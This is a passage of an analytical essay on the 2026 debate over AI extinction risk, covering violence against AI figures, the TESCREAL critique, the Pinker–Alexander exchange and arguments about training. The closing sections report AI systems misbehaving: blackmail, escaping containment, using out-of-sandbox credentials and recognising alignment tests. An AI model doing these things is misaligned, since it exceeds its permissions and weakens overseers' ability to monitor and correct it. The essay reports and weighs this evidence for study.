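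Data centres may be relatively easy to destroy. Forever Wars' *When The War Goes AI, The Data Centers Will Be Targets* recounts that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the 2026 war with Iran, and that Amazon expected a prolonged recovery. But those sites were not hidden and the war had already begun, so the attacks are poor evidence about whether a coalition could find a secret data centre or bomb one without starting a war.

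### The attack on Altman's home

Yudkowsky wrote the essay three days after an attack on Altman's house in San Francisco. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate, and security staff put out the fire. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), the charges against him include attempted murder and arson. The man had published an essay warning that AI would wipe out humanity, and had posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI had no other connection with him and condemned the attack.

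Altman posted a photograph of his husband and child, hoping to discourage another attack (Wong, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*). Reactions online differed by generation (Roytburg, 2026, *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman’s house*). There was other violence over AI that month. A few days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre, and had left a note reading "no data centers" (Platformer, *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*). People oppose data centres for many reasons, and the note gives no sign that the gunman feared extinction.

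Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, argued that people who believe the title of Yudkowsky's book should say so as a statement of cause and effect, without treating AI developers as mass murderers. On SneerClub, gerikson (2026) objected that this evaded the question of how to stop anyone from building superintelligence, since political violence is one of the options, though he allowed that ruling it out was "a start". A poster called scruiser replied by summarizing Yudkowsky's new essay as arguing that lone acts of violence achieve nothing, because anyone could build superintelligence, and that only states can enforce a worldwide ban.

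That summary is accurate, and it answers gerikson. Yudkowsky argues that if one executive or company disappeared, others would buy the chips and hire the researchers. Even a national ban would leave people exposed to a superintelligence built abroad. Attacks would also reduce public sympathy for his movement. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can therefore still have a practical reason to reject violence, as well as the moral one.

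Yudkowsky takes a risk by relying so heavily on the practical argument against violence, that it would not work. He compares violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. One reader objected that the attacker would not see his own reasoning in this comparison, because he probably believed that removing Altman would gain time. Another had reviewed the research on protest and was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40 per cent confident that they backfire. A third suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. PauseAI said that violence against anyone contradicts everything it stands for, an objection that does not depend on whether violence works. Yudkowsky defends his approach by saying that he was writing partly for people who will not listen to a moral appeal.

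Yudkowsky also rejects the accusation of "stochastic terrorism", which means making violence by some unknown person more likely without ordering it. He says leaders should ask their followers to stay peaceful but cannot guarantee that everyone will, and that the public still needs to discuss the danger. This is reasonable, since a claim isn't false just because someone who believes it turns violent. But the risk of violence does give him a strong reason to be brief and clear. CinnasVerses (2026), another SneerClub poster, suspected that he writes so much, and so confusingly, that many of his followers don't know his main messages. A sympathetic reader of the essay also wanted shorter versions, to help calm people who might turn violent.

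## TESCREAL and judging an argument by its origins

Some critics object to the movement Yudkowsky comes from as well as to his policies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this objection in an academic paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could take on any intellectual task. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they ask which ideologies drive the race and trace them back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

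### Seven movements in one acronym

Torres coined the acronym and explained it to general readers in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The letters roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared.

| Movement | Torres's account of it |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Using technology to turn humans into "posthumans", who might be immortal or extremely intelligent |
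| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s and early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | The expectation that runaway progress, perhaps through self-improving AI, will bring about the transhumanist future |
| Cosmism | The hope that people will merge with machines, upload their minds and re-engineer space and time |
| Rationalism | The rationalist community's attempt to make people reason better |
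| Effective altruism | The use of similar methods, such as calculating expected value, to do more good |
| Longtermism | The view that our top priority should be the vast number of people who could live in the far future |

Torres calls extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism variations on transhumanism, so the seven names cover about four distinct movements. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share a history and many members, and all expect technology to lead to either paradise or apocalypse. They also find discriminatory attitudes throughout, including a preoccupation with IQ, and point to the money and influence of billionaires such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel.

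Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL movements to eugenics through transhumanism. Followers of the Victorian scientist Francis Galton tried to improve humanity by encouraging some people to have children and stopping others. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics and date its decline to the 1970s. In the 1990s genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering people within one generation, and they see the TESCREAL movements as examples of a second wave. Torres's most concrete link is the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also cites Nick Bostrom, a leading longtermist philosopher, who wrote that humanity might become less intelligent if clever people kept having fewer children.

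This is fair evidence that transhumanism has roots in eugenics and that some later transhumanists had similar worries. But the AI doom claim is about what training does to a machine, so this history has little bearing on whether that claim is true.

Part of the paper doesn't depend on this history. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because its makers never settle what people should and should not use it for. They want developers to build systems with a defined purpose instead. They therefore agree with Yudkowsky that companies should not be racing to build AGI, but for a different reason. In their view, warnings about extinction let companies pose as guardians of humanity while their products harm workers and users.

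### Stacey's use of the term

Stacey uses the word TESCREAL in passing and doesn't define it. In one post he described a list of public figures from science and business as a cocktail-party set "with a dose of TESCREAL". In a thread of reading suggestions on awful.systems, he said that the science writer Adam Becker apparently had a new book attacking "TESCREAL-ism and Silicon Valley ideology". He then warned people against Becker's earlier book, *What Is Real?*, which is about quantum mechanics.

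He did so because of its errors. Stacey wrote that Becker misreports the paper in which Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen set out their thought experiment, one of the foundations of the study of entanglement. He also complained that Becker makes a fuss about physicists ignoring Grete Hermann's criticism of the mathematician John von Neumann but never explains what Hermann herself thought about quantum mechanics. Stacey has a position in the dispute over what quantum theory means, and he didn't quote the passages, so a reader would have to check the book.

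Stacey was right to judge Becker's book by its claims, since Becker's opposition to Silicon Valley ideology did not make him right about Einstein. By the same standard, Yudkowsky's place in that ideology does not make him wrong about alignment, though Stacey did not draw that conclusion.

In the same post, Stacey dismissed the Sequences as cult writing, a view close to that of Gebru and Torres. Comparing Yudkowsky with Kurzweil, he said the bulk of Yudkowsky's text had helped to establish "an elect group of the saved". Torres likewise describes the TESCREAL bundle as a secular religion, with a heaven that people build for themselves and an AI in place of God.

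The rest of Stacey's account is his own. Torres groups Kurzweil and Yudkowsky by the future they both hope for, but Stacey distinguishes them by how they treat their readers. He thought Yudkowsky's self-help appealed to former gifted children who were burning out, and he saw nothing like it in Kurzweil. He didn't mention eugenics in that comparison, and his account of how a community forms around a body of writing could be true even if the history in the TESCREAL paper were wrong.

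### Do the members agree with each other?

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats people who disagree as if they held a single ideology. Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths, but both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free criticism would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But people who share some assumptions don't necessarily share all their beliefs. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

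Torres's article is open to this objection because it contains two definitions of a TESCREAList. Torres first uses the word only for people who endorse most or all of the bundle, but later applies it to anyone with links to more than one of the movements. A LessWrong reader who donates malaria nets could meet the looser definition without wanting to become posthuman.

Estimates of the danger also differ widely within the bundle. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent without aggressive government action. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) points out in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Scott Alexander has put it between one in five and one in three.

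Torres uses longtermism to explain why Yudkowsky would risk nuclear war. On this view, survivors of a war could rebuild and eventually settle space, whereas extinction would end that hope. Yudkowsky did once reason like this when asked how many people could die to prevent AGI, replying that if a viable population survived, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". But his policy doesn't depend on longtermism, because anyone who expects AI to kill the eight billion people now alive has a reason to risk a war. Brennan adds that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945.

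Brennan is less fair to Torres. Brennan cites Torres's calls to halt innovation and economic growth, traces the whole critique to a rejection of technological progress, and asks what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. This also judges an argument by its origins, because the seven movements could share a history and a membership even if Brennan describes Torres accurately.

### What a movement's history can prove

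In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, David Karpf (2026) makes a more modest argument from origins. He accepts that AI researchers who warn of extinction mean what they say and are not just marketing their products. But he observes that nearly all of the AI safety community belongs to the rationalist community, and he argues that their sincerity is no reason for anyone else to believe them.

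Karpf's argument concerns how much weight to give testimony, and an example with invented numbers shows how much difference it can make. Suppose a reader gives the AI doom claim a 10 per cent chance before hearing from experts. Suppose also that experts would raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. An alarm is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so hearing one raises the reader's odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31 per cent.

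Now suppose the reader learns that these experts belong to a movement that would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time whether or not the claim was true. Their warning is then no evidence either way, so the reader should go back to 10 per cent. To go below that, the reader would need evidence against the claim itself, which facts about the movement don't provide.

A movement's history can still suggest which premises to examine. Gebru and Torres trace the preoccupation with IQ to eugenics, and people who think of intelligence as a single quantity may find it easier to believe MIRI's premise that AI will keep improving past the human level. But critics have to show that this view of intelligence is mistaken, which they can do without referring to eugenics.

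Suspicion of motives has similar limits. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers the claim that AI companies warn of extinction to raise their share prices or keep out competitors. He points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good reply to that claim, but it also fits the TESCREAL thesis well, because Torres argues that the ideology came first and helped create companies such as OpenAI.

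### Refusing to debate

By February 2026 Stacey had posted a comment saying that awful.systems is neither a debate club nor a peer-review club. He wrote that nobody there has to "nitpick individual sentences in a preprint", especially when discussing the wider failings of a field's research culture would be more interesting and valuable.

There is a reasonable case for this. Refuting a bad argument can take much longer than making one, and Yudkowsky has written a great deal. A forum that openly exists for mockery also doesn't mislead anyone about what it offers. Public debates also have faults. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate, arguing that such debates reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that they are bad for finding the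 truth.

However, judging a research culture requires judging particular pieces of research, and somebody has to check those judgments. Stacey accused LessWrong's members of never calling each other out. In a forum where nobody is obliged to check anything, members may also let errors pass, though another participant did correct his remark about entropy. Stacey has done some checking himself, when he looked over the corrected lesson on half-silvered mirrors.

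Pinker's refusal was narrower than Stacey's. He declined to appear on stage, but he set out four arguments in writing and invited a reply, so readers could judge whether Alexander had an answer.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

Pinker has not always kept ideas and people apart. In remarks that appear in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he said that people worried about AI share a bad habit of piling one dubious assumption on another, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. It is fair to criticise an argument for its dubious assumptions, but not for its proponents' membership in a community. In 2026 Alexander accused him of promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker said the accusation puzzled him. He still thought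 most of the doom scenarios were preposterous, but said that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person.

One of Pinker's four arguments is that such scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

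Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of the human level. He cited research showing that mental abilities tend to go together in humans, other primates and rats. The same is true of AI models, as the best translators also tend to be the best forecasters. He reminded Pinker of a 2022 discussion about why GPT-3 could not add one trophy to two. Pinker had guessed that larger models would not get past such failures. GPT-4 managed the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

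Alexander has the better case on whether AI will surpass people. His argument only requires abilities to improve together, which they have so far. It doesn't require intelligence to be a single substance. Pinker is still right that a more intelligent system needs data, as the example of the falling apple showed. That may slow an AI down, but people need data too, so it doesn't stop AI from surpassing them.

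Pinker's longer reply, from November 2026, opens with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In the scenario, an AI kills most people with biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. It is easy to ridicule, and each added detail makes it less probable. But the AI doom claim doesn't depend on it, because an AI might kill everyone in some other way.

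### Barnett and colleagues on training

Barnett and colleagues focus on whether training will give an AI the wrong goals. They run an AI company and say critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the answer. If a motive were enough to refute an argument, we could reject theirs without reading it.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat MIRI's comparison of AI training to evolution. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can only select genes, which don't record what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts all the numbers that determine the system's behaviour. They think this is more like raising a child, and a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

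This seriously weakens the comparison with evolution. But gradient descent still adjusts the numbers according to what the system produces, so MIRI's problem of inner alignment remains.

Barnett and colleagues also call the theory unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as very weak evidence of friendly goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same logic, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The comparison isn't quite fair, since nobody has trained the coworker to seem harmless, but they are right that the suspicion needs its own evidence. One defender of Yudkowsky and Soares answered that a logical argument can be valid without experiments. That is true, but whether training produces dangerous goals is an empirical question that logic alone cannot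 answer.

The book's online appendix does offer some evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that these are rare and recognisably human failings, so they do not support a theory of alien drives. Their objection to the theory is reasonable, but a superintelligence with human vices could still be very dangerous.

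Their most important argument is that developers will get more than one try, because AI will pass through many stages between helpless and all-powerful, and people can find and correct faults at each one. They say Microsoft is already at such a stage, since nobody could easily switch it off but it could not easily take over the world. They credit this process of correction with making each generation of GPT more controllable. Their argument can be partly tested, and several events in 2026 are relevant to it.

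### The evidence from 2026

Readers who distrust the rationalist community can find warnings elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we do not know how to control it, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. These opinions give good reason to take the danger seriously, but they do little to support a figure as high as MIRI's.

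OpenAI did more than issue a warning. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Pausing is expensive for a company with competitors, so the decision is stronger evidence of concern than a public statement. OpenAI failed to contain a model, but it found the problem and could still stop the work.

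Anthropic has measured a related kind of failure by testing its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. Other researchers can repeat a test and count the violations themselves, even though Karpf might suspect the people who first ran it of being rationalists.

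Barnett and colleagues would expect this improvement if developers can correct faults from one version to the next. But MIRI thinks any one violation by a superintelligence could be fatal, in which case 31 in 1,000 would be far too many. The sandbox results cannot settle that disagreement, because a model that uses a password it shouldn't have is not necessarily trying to harm anyone, and these models were not strong enough to defeat everyone who might stop them.

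Some of the improvement may also come from the model recognising that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. That does not prove the model was hiding anything. But to estimate the risk of extinction, researchers would need to know how an AI behaves when it is sure nobody is testing it and is powerful enough to resist correction, and they cannot safely run that experiment.
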